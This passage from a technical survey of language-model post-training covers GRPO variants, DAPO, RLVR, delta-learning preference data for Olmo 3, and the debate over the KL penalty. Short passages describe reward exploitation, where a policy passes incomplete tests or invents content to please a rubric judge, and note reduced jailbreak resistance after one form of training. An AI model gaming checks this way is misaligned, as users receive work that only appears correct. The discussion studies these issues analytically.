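| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 48% | 23% |

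The division roughly doubles the relative weight of prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. The one rare success on a hard prompt gets an advantage of 3.9, which is larger than responses to an evenly split prompt get, but this is not true of the hard prompt as a whole. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, overstates the effect when it says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. Whether hard prompts should get the extra weight has to be tested empirically, because it can't be determined from the derivation.

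Liu and colleagues corrected GRPO by removing both divisions, which made its advantage the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended RLOO a year earlier.

### DAPO's changes and who used them

The DAPO report is dated four days before the paper by Liu and colleagues and contains a similar repair, reached by a different route. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain GRPO and scored 30% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same size of model. They then added changes one at a time:

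| Change added | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize responses gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42% |
| Replace prompts with all-correct or all-wrong groups | 50% |

DAPO weights all tokens equally, which corresponds to Dr. GRPO's length correction. The team adopted this because long, repetitive gibberish was going unpenalized and the model was learning too little from good long solutions. The change added only 1 point, though the team reports that it also made training more stable. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO removes, so both methods correct for length but they handle question difficulty differently.

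Of DAPO's changes, replacing uninformative prompts produced the largest gain. As the model improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, so a growing share of each batch produces no update. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods to the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Because the DAPO team tested the changes in only one order, each gain may depend on the earlier changes.

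DAPO modestly encourages exploration by raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Training therefore favors tokens that are already likely, and the responses in a group become nearly identical. Theorists had proposed exploration bonuses for a related problem in 2024, but the DAPO team raised the limit after seeing the variety of its samples collapse.

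*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model for businesses, describes training with a modified version of DAPO. The model's developers kept DAPO's main changes, made prompt sampling more efficient and added further limits on updates, because DAPO had been unstable on large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. This is a clear case of adoption, but the developers adopted a tested engineering recipe with public code, half of it from a company.

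Experiments on pretrained models in the paper by Liu and colleagues also influenced the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five math benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% when the question was placed in the prompt template used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning that starts with the wrong template first has to restore the performance lost to the template, and this recovery looks like learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) cite this problem in *Olmo 3* as one reason for releasing RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning from a base model whose pretraining data are public.

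### What remained of preference theory

Several parts of the preference theory don't apply when rewards are checked automatically. Without comparisons, it doesn't matter whether human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the exponential factor that this model brings into the bounds for χPO and XPO disappears. Developers also don't have to estimate an unknown reward. The pessimism of Zhu and colleagues protects against responses that look good only because few people have judged them, but a program that checks answers is as reliable on an unfamiliar solution as on a common one. Liu and colleagues cite this reliability as a reason for dropping the KL penalty.

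Coverage by the starting model still matters, because a policy that never produces a correct response never receives a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether pretrained models could solve problems within eight attempts before training them. All the models did so often enough to receive rewards, and the Qwen2.5 models did best, which may explain why so many academic groups chose them.

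Sampling from the current policy also remained useful. In *DeepSeekMath*, training on correct solutions from the current model worked clearly better than training on correct solutions collected once from the starting model. The two methods performed similarly early in training, when the current model was still close to the starting model, and the difference emerged later. DeepSeek published this result three months before the main papers on online preference data.

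Automatic checking changed the form of reward exploitation. The DAPO team chose a rule over a reward model to avoid the problem. A rule doesn't reward an answer for being long or flattering, as a reward model can. But it covers only what its programmer thought to check, so the reward can be known exactly and still differ from the goal. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass an incomplete set of tests without doing what the user wanted.

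### When checking is easier than generating

RLVR helps to explain a puzzling result from the experiment by Tang and colleagues: online training with a learned reward beats offline training even when all its labels come from the same fixed comparisons and so add no information about human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline methods reach the same solution, whatever the coverage or size of the dataset, if the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions and training is exact.

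In practice, online training beats offline training, which contradicts the theorem, so "All Roads Lead to Likelihood" looked for the assumption that fails. Its experiments trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss, starting model and comparisons for online and offline training. Online training still did better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain did not come simply from having more samples. Online training also kept its advantage when all the comparisons came from a single model, so the advantage did not depend on varied data. Three of the researchers had worked on the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, and they now judged that drift from the reference model explained only part of the gap.

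They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, just as a filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check but hard to produce. A network can learn a simple judge from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple judge. DPO has to learn the harder task of writing directly from the same comparisons. They supported this explanation by showing that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones.

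If this account is right, the online advantage should vanish when writing is no harder than judging. The team tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, online training gained at most about 1 percentage point. In the other test, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. A network can learn that reward only by in effect memorizing the reference, which is also all it needs to write the ideal summary, and the online advantage disappeared. Both tests used small models on one dataset, and shortening a summary changes more than its difficulty, but few theories of online training have been tested as directly.

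The experiments used only learned judges, so applying their results to RLVR is an extrapolation, though a natural one, since a program that compares two numbers doesn't have to be learned. RLVR also avoids the limit on information that makes RLHF puzzling, because each time a checker marks a new solution, it adds a fact that no earlier dataset contained. The theory explains the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but it came after both models.

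### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Yue and colleagues tried to determine whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to compare pretrained or instruction-tuned models with versions trained by RLVR. The comparison covered math, coding and questions about images.

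With one attempt, the RLVR models were better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, success rate | Problem B, success rate | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
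| Before RLVR | 30% | 1% | 16% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did expand the range.

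DeepSeek had seen the first half of this result a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across many samples more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this was because they had used familiar questions and plain sampling, not because of a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

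One objection is that the original model may sometimes succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes, and found that the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. The coding results are more convincing, because guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test. Leaked test data could also inflate the original model's score at large $k$, particularly for Qwen models, though Yue and colleagues also tested a Llama model. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a benchmark appears in a model's training data, meaningless rewards can seem to work as well as correct ones.

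The deeper disagreement is over what counts as already having an ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and further training can start from there. Formally, the original model could already produce the solution, but in practice nobody could have found it by sampling. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would succeed with enough attempts, which is why they limit the number of attempts, $k$, to realistic values.

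This is the reasoning behind training on a curriculum, in which problems become harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues concluded otherwise, but the two claims are compatible if the earlier conclusion applies only to the RLVR runs that were public in early 2025, not to the method in general. Yue and colleagues allow for this themselves, and suggest that longer training and interaction over several turns might overcome the limit.

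### Where preferences remain

Many training recipes added RLVR and kept preference training. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on demonstrations, then with DPO, then with RLVR, and report gains from each stage. Some open models of 2026, including Bielik 11B v3 and Rufus-Air, still rely on learned preferences.

Open-ended conversation is the main reason that automatically checked rewards aren't enough on their own. In the Olmo team's tests, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 92.6% on MATH but only 26.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 87.4% and 65.5%. AlpacaEval has the weaknesses of any automatic judge, but a gap this large suggests that skill in mathematics doesn't by itself produce answers that people like. The Olmo team included general chat in its last stage of training, although no program can decide whether a chat response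 is good.

Tasks such as writing have no answer to look up, so reinforcement learning on them needs another source of rewards. One is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a score or choosing between two answers. Another is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Writing-Zero* (2025) attempts to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to such tasks.

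A rubric for a question about a medicine might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for warning of a dangerous interaction and 2 for plain language. Four responses that earn 8, 5, 5 and 2 points would have GRPO advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the policy could train on them just as it trains on math. But someone has to decide that the dose is worth more than plain language, and that is a matter of preference. The judge can also be wrong, and if it gives 3 points for any interaction that sounds plausible, the policy can learn to invent one.

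## How one academic result entered an open model, 2025

Most teams working on reasoning models had left out preference training, but Ettinger and colleagues kept a DPO stage when they built the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They designed its data around a result from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), published four months earlier. That paper proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. Most recipes for preference data assume that the preferred response has to be excellent, and builders use strong models to write and judge it.

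### Learning from two weak answers

The effect is clearest in a toy experiment in which Geng and colleagues treated more bold headings as better. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

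Imitation training moved the model toward using three headings. DPO trained it to use more headings, but the preference pairs set no limit on the number, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

The same thing happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model solved 76.0% of them, while Llama 3.2 3B solved 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B solved 44.4%. Geng and Lambert report that training Tülu to imitate the 3B model's answers lowered its score to 70.3% (*Research in the Wild*, 2026, a slide presentation on the paper and its later use). DPO on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was marked as preferred over the 1B model's raised it to 81.5%.

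### Small Qwen models in place of GPT-4o

The larger test was against Tülu 3's own preference data, for which a pool of 22 models answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o rated the answers, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models and always marked the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without checking whether it was. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

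| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The small lead over Tülu 3's data comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Both models average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. Matching the original with such cheap data is still a strong result.

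But the "weak" Qwen 2.5 3B, though about as good as the student on average, scored 63.1% on MATH, compared with the student's 31.2%. The student's rise to 42.6% on MATH may therefore come partly from learning from a model that was better at math. The GSM8K experiment avoids this problem because neither Llama model was better than the student.

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. The student improved more as the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the paired answers grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the gains leveled off. Once the chosen answers were as good as the student's own, making them better hardly helped. Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another large model. As the student trained on these datasets, it became less likely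 to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. The team suspects that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the student's.

Training on the best Qwen pairs lowered the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that the student resisted from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on Tülu 3's data instead lowered it to 79.1%. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the Qwen pairs probably taught the student to resist jailbreaks less.

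### A proof for linear classifiers

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that labels an input $x$ by the sign of $\langle\theta, x\rangle$, and a vector $\theta^*$ gives the true labels. Inputs are Gaussian, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of that angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the better and worse teachers.

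Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, then, the student moves along the difference between the teachers' vectors, scaled to unit length. That difference always points partly toward $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are, because $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. The student can improve if

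$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$$

Here $e_0$ is the student's error, the component of its unit vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the perpendicular component of the difference between the teachers. The right-hand side is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy, teachers with 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

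The improvement can be tiny. In that example, the student can reach at most about 80.2% if all the errors are exactly perpendicular. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up following only the difference vector and falls to about 57%, below both teachers, so the proof requires training to stop early. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model, and assumes random errors, which is optimistic for language models that have learned from much of the same text. It helps explain why weak pairs can provide a useful training direction, but not why they raised GSM8K by 5.5 points.

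### Olmo 3's preference stage

The Olmo team tried the idea for practical reasons. According to Ettinger and colleagues, training their fine-tuned model further to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made it worse. The method used for Tülu 3 was also hard to repeat, because it needs answers from many different models and few open models showed their reasoning.

The Olmo team therefore used Qwen3 32B's reasoning as the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one for 200,000 prompts. They filtered only the chosen responses, since a mistake in a rejected response might be a useful contrast. The chosen responses came from a model much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, so this did not test the paper's boldest claim. The team borrowed the paper's rule of pairing models by size and its idea that a very bad rejected response can make a good chosen one useful again.

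The scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, show what each stage added:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

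DPO produced nearly all the improvement on LiveCodeBench and most of it on AIME 2025 and in chat. Reinforcement learning, with a modified GRPO loss, produced all the improvement in following precise instructions. Ettinger and colleagues also report that DPO prepared the model for effective reinforcement learning. The size of that benefit can't be determined from these scores, because they don't include a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the imitation checkpoint.

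For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing out its reasoning, the team had more models to draw on. It combined pairs chosen by model size with pairs chosen by a judge model and found that the two kinds complemented each other. According to Geng and Lambert, the team also changed the judged pairs by making sure the pool included weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

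### What the paper had not covered

Geng and Lambert's presentation is mostly about the problems that arose in applying the paper's result to the model. Some were in the data. Trained models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Models also scored better on hallucination tests while seeming to hallucinate more in use, which the presentation appears to attribute to length bias. The paper's experiments did little to reveal this problem, because the preferred answers in its best dataset were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777. Choosing the mix of prompts was harder still. The Olmo team tried three promising mixes for the reasoning model and kept the one that scored best.

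The order of the stages caused another problem. The weaker of two imitation checkpoints became the much stronger model after DPO. For a paper, researchers can hold the starting model fixed and study preference training alone, but in a laboratory one group is still improving the imitation stage while another works on DPO. If the first group hands over its highest-scoring checkpoint, the final model may be worse.

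Training at a larger scale also failed for reasons unrelated to preferences. The fixes included changes to the settings for communication between GPUs and for how the software divides the model among them. Testing all the candidate learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter model should have taken about 18 hours, but it took several days because the cluster was unstable.

Another team had a different problem when it reused Olmo 3's preference data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that was less accurate after DPO than at its imitation checkpoint, although the same recipe caused no such loss in a model without experts. Mixture-of-experts training includes adjustments that spread tokens evenly among the experts, and the team had set these for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. Once the team turned them off, DPO preserved the model's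 reasoning.

Olmo 3 is a documented case of adoption, but four of the paper's seven authors are also on the Olmo 3 author list, and Scott Geng, the paper's first author, was a core contributor to the model. The people who knew the method best were therefore available to repair it. The Instella team, which used a finished dataset, is better evidence that the result could spread further. Ettinger and colleagues justify their data with the intuition and the pairing rule, neither of which requires the proof.

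### DPO in other open models

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 came out in July 2025, the same month as the paper, and applied DPO to reasoning after imitation training. Geng and Lambert say its builders converged on similar preference data. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, also has an offline preference stage. According to Lambert, this stage combines DPO with a loss computed on responses individually labeled good or bad, and a generative reward model scores the data.

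The most informative later case is a small math model. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe how they first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to match a stronger model's token probabilities, then applied length-normalized DPO to about 18,000 of Olmo 3's math pairs. Reinforcement learning followed. They tested each stage on seven math benchmarks with two limits on the combined length of prompt and response. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

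| Stage | Limit of about 64,000 tokens | Limit of about 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.3 | +7.8 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | +8.4 | −0.6 |

With the shorter response limit, DPO seems useless and reinforcement learning seems to produce all the improvement. With the longer limit, the result is reversed. DPO had made responses longer, by 28% on AIME 2025 and 59% on a set of research-level problems, so many probably reached the shorter limit before they were complete. The first round of reinforcement learning made responses much shorter again, and most of its apparent gain seems to come from more of them finishing within the limit. The team also changed how many requests it ran at once between the two sets of tests, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Whether the tests support the claim that reinforcement learning gains more after DPO therefore depends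 on the response limit.

Limite also comes closer than Olmo 3 to testing the original hypothesis. With the longer limit, it scored 79.6% on AIME 2025 before DPO and 87.3% after. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, scored 70.9% in the Olmo team's tests. The two teams tested under different conditions, and longer reasoning accounts for some of the gain, but Limite apparently improved by learning from a model that was worse than it was on AIME.

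Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. In his view, it suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw on many teacher models, while most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that could produce better models. Limite's score on BeyondAIME, a set of harder problems, rose from 66.0% after DPO to 74.3% in the finished model, after more imitation, checkpoint averaging and reinforcement learning. This fits Lambert's view but doesn't show that DPO limits the final result, because later stages usually improve a model whatever came before them. Showing that would require training the best available recipe with and without DPO. Lambert offers his account as a set of hypotheses, and his claim about well-funded laboratories is hard to check from published reports.

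### Pairs that the student did not write

Delta learning seems to conflict with the advice to train on the model's own responses, and Lambert recommends both in the same lecture. The Tülu 3 team had found that including some of the model's own responses helps DPO adjust the tokens the model produces. Yet the small Qwen models' pairs worked as well as Tülu 3's data, even though only Tülu 3's data included responses from the model being trained.

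That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it changed who wrote the responses, the size of the quality gap and the labeling method at once. Geng and colleagues also found that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's raised its average by 0.4 points, while training it on pairs written entirely by weaker models raised it by 0.6. The prompts differed, and both gains are small. A proper test would keep the quality gap fixed and vary only who wrote the responses.

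Both ideas may be right. The student learns which way to move from a large gap between the two responses in a pair, and its own responses show where it starts. The damaging pairs, made of very strong answers from large Qwen models, had a small gap and were far from anything the student would write. Olmo 3 and Limite were also trained with reinforcement learning after DPO, which can correct some of the drift that DPO leaves. A builder who stops after DPO doesn't get that correction, and so has more reason to include the student's own responses in the pairs.

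## The penalty for leaving the starting model, 2024 to 2026

Olmo 3's DPO stage compared the policy with a frozen reference model on every training pair. The reinforcement-learning stage that followed used no reference model, because Ettinger and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from GRPO. Most preference theory since 2023 starts from an objective that contains this penalty. By 2025, many builders had dropped it, and others were measuring drift from a more recent version of the policy.

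### What theorists gain from the penalty

The penalty gives each prompt exactly one optimal policy, which reweights the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Without it, a prompt with two equally good answers would have infinitely many optimal policies, since any mixture of the two is equally good. DPO, χPO and the proof behind the imitation term all need a unique solution of this kind.

The penalty also makes small errors in the reward cheaper. For any policy $\pi$, the shortfall from the best value of the penalized objective is

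$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

If a policy is optimal for a fitted reward with small errors $e$, its KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/2\beta^2$, so its shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, halving the typical error from 0.02 to 0.01 cuts the shortfall to a quarter, from 0.002 to 0.0005. Reward errors are usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, which makes the shortfall inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. In 2024, Heyang Zhao and colleagues proved a guarantee of this type, in which on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough to get within a small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Earlier analyses had needed $1/\varepsilon^2$. Later work showed that the total loss during online learning can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

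These guarantees are relative to the best penalized policy, which may have a much lower reward than the best policy overall. A developer who wants the highest reward has to lower $\beta$ roughly in proportion to the acceptable error $\varepsilon$. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon$ in the formula above gives a shortfall of $\mathrm{Var}(e)/2\varepsilon$, and keeping that below $\varepsilon$ again takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The faster rate is therefore useful mainly to developers who want to stay near the reference model for its own sake.

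### Why builders removed it

The DAPO team dropped the penalty in March 2025, arguing that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The Dr. GRPO paper did the same that month because an automatic checker stays reliable on unfamiliar responses. Ettinger and colleagues cite both, along with the open model GLM-4.5, as evidence that removing the penalty is common practice. They add that removal permits "less-restricted policy updates" and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training." Their list of seven changes to GRPO includes removal but gives no separate measurement of its effect.

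Tencent's Hunyuan team also followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on responses of up to 128,000 tokens, and its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% to 85.1%. A large gain in mathematics therefore does not require the penalty. But Ziegler's team had introduced it partly to keep outputs varied, and Du and colleagues had to do this another way. When the model's choices became too predictable, they stopped training on tokens in correct responses that the model already predicted with near certainty. DAPO's higher clipping limit had the same purpose.

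PhysicsWallah, a smaller developer, had a simpler reason for omitting the penalty. The education company built Aryabhata 2, a model for Indian entrance examinations, from OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of the team's two H100 GPUs. The team trained only low-rank adapters, which made up 0.15% of the parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. In principle, the same copy of the model could have supplied the reference probabilities with its adapters switched off, so the obstacle may have been the software setup more than the penalty itself.

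Other builders kept the KL penalty. *Bielik v3 Small* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the description of GRPO training on 12,000 Polish math problems with checkable answers, and gives the usual reason, that it stops the policy from moving too far from the reference model. DeepSeek-V3.2 reportedly varies the penalty's strength by domain.

A third option is to keep the penalty but update the reference model. The team behind ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps, periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had found that the penalty for leaving a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's progress. The Aryabhata 2 team borrowed ProRL's long schedule, with about 5,000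 steps in the main phase, but had no reference to reset. When the reward stopped improving, they averaged the weights of several earlier checkpoints instead.

All of these reasons are practical (memory, speed, stability, or another team's example), and none refers to the learning rates theorists had proved for the penalized objective.

### Learned rewards and checked answers

The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward is an estimate. In the earlier example of unreliable comparisons, the fitted rewards were 0.85 for A, 0 for B and 1.39 for C, but C's reward was estimated from only five comparisons. Suppose that C is really no better than B and the reference model gives each response a third of the time.

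| Policy | Probability of C | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Best policy with $\beta = 1$ | 55% | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| Best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ | over 99% | 1.39 | 0.00 |

The mistake about C barely lowers the true reward under the strong penalty, but under the weak one the policy loses all the true reward it started with. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives this trade-off between KL divergence and true reward exactly for a finite set of responses. In the limit of no penalty, the policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, however few comparisons support the estimate.

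A program that compares a number with the known answer makes no such sampling errors, so builders who train on checked answers lose little by giving up this particular protection. Even with learned rewards, stopping training early may provide the same protection, since Gao and colleagues had found that it had much the same effect as the penalty.

Olmo 3 doesn't fit neatly into either category. About 21,000 of its 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat, and a Qwen3 model scored the responses to these between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues left out the penalty for these prompts too, and their statement about overoptimization covers the whole run. Automatic checks on the other four fifths of the prompts may have limited any harm from training on the judge's scores, so the run is weak evidence about training on such scores alone.

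*ARMOR* (2026) reports less success without the penalty. Its experiments focus on the point in training where overoptimization begins. They resume training from the best policy so far, with penalties of various strengths for leaving it, to test whether any of them could reverse the decline. None made training both stable and productive, and performance stagnated. The proposed explanation is that the usual KL penalty discourages responses that the reference model would rarely give, but does little to stop the policy from abandoning good responses that the reference model does give.

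Arithmetic supports the second half of this. If a policy abandons responses that made up a tenth of the reference model's output and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL divergence is only $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 nats. If the abandoned responses made up half the output, the divergence is still only 0.69 nats. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes research that questions this traditional view of the penalty's direction. In that account, whether a policy keeps its variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how large the rewards are relative to differences in the reference probabilities. ARMOR's evidence that the penalties failed is therefore clearer than its explanation of why they did.

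### Whether fresh samples keep the policy close

Another argument for removing the penalty is that on-policy training may not need it. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues argued in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model, measured by KL divergence, so the model forgets less than it does when trained by imitation.

The reason is easiest to see with pass-or-fail rewards. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the wrong responses and scale up the right ones in proportion. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/p)$ nats, or 0.69 for a prompt the model already solves half the time. If the model instead learns to copy a solution it would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats. On-policy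 training can only reinforce responses the model already produces, so it is more likely to end up near the smallest change.

A policy trained without a KL penalty may end up different from one trained with a vanishingly small penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then an answer. Without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Suppose a model uses one valid strategy 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a vanishingly small penalty, the optimal policy uses the first strategy 75% of the time and the second 25%, which preserves their original ratio. If the policy collapses, it uses only the first. Both policies always succeed on this prompt, but the collapsed policy has lost a strategy that a harder problem might need. Yue and colleagues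 had observed a loss of this general kind when they gave trained models hundreds of attempts at a problem.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) finds that in distillation, the learning rate affects forgetting more than whether the student or another model wrote the training responses. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, some of the closeness to the starting model that researchers attribute to on-policy data may come from the very small learning rates usually used with it, such as $10^{-6}$ in Aryabhata 2. But distillation has no reward to maximize, so this evidence is indirect.

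### The penalty that the code applied

Experiments can test whether the penalty helps only if their code applies it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that several popular implementations apply a different penalty or none.

Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward, which leads to the right updates. GRPO instead puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it. This gives the wrong updates because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Changing the policy changes both the quantity being averaged and how likely each response is to be sampled, but differentiating a sample estimate accounts only for the first change.

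The result depends on the formula. Write $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for a sampled response:

| Estimate | Correct on average? | What differentiating it does |
|---|---|---|
| $\log z$ | Yes | Adds noise, with no penalty on average |
| $\log z + 1/z - 1$ | Yes | Reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with the two models exchanged |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log z)^2$ | No | Reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended |

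Only one formula gives the right update, and it is also the only one that misestimates the divergence. GRPO uses the second formula, which became popular because it is less noisy than the first. Tang and Munos call the second formula's effect on the policy "incidental" because it comes entirely from the extra term that reduces the noise.

With the two models exchanged, the optimal policy is no longer the one from which DPO follows. It becomes

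$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows the difference:

| Response | Intended, $\beta = 1$ | Applied, $\beta = 1$ | Intended, $\beta = 0.5$ | Applied, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
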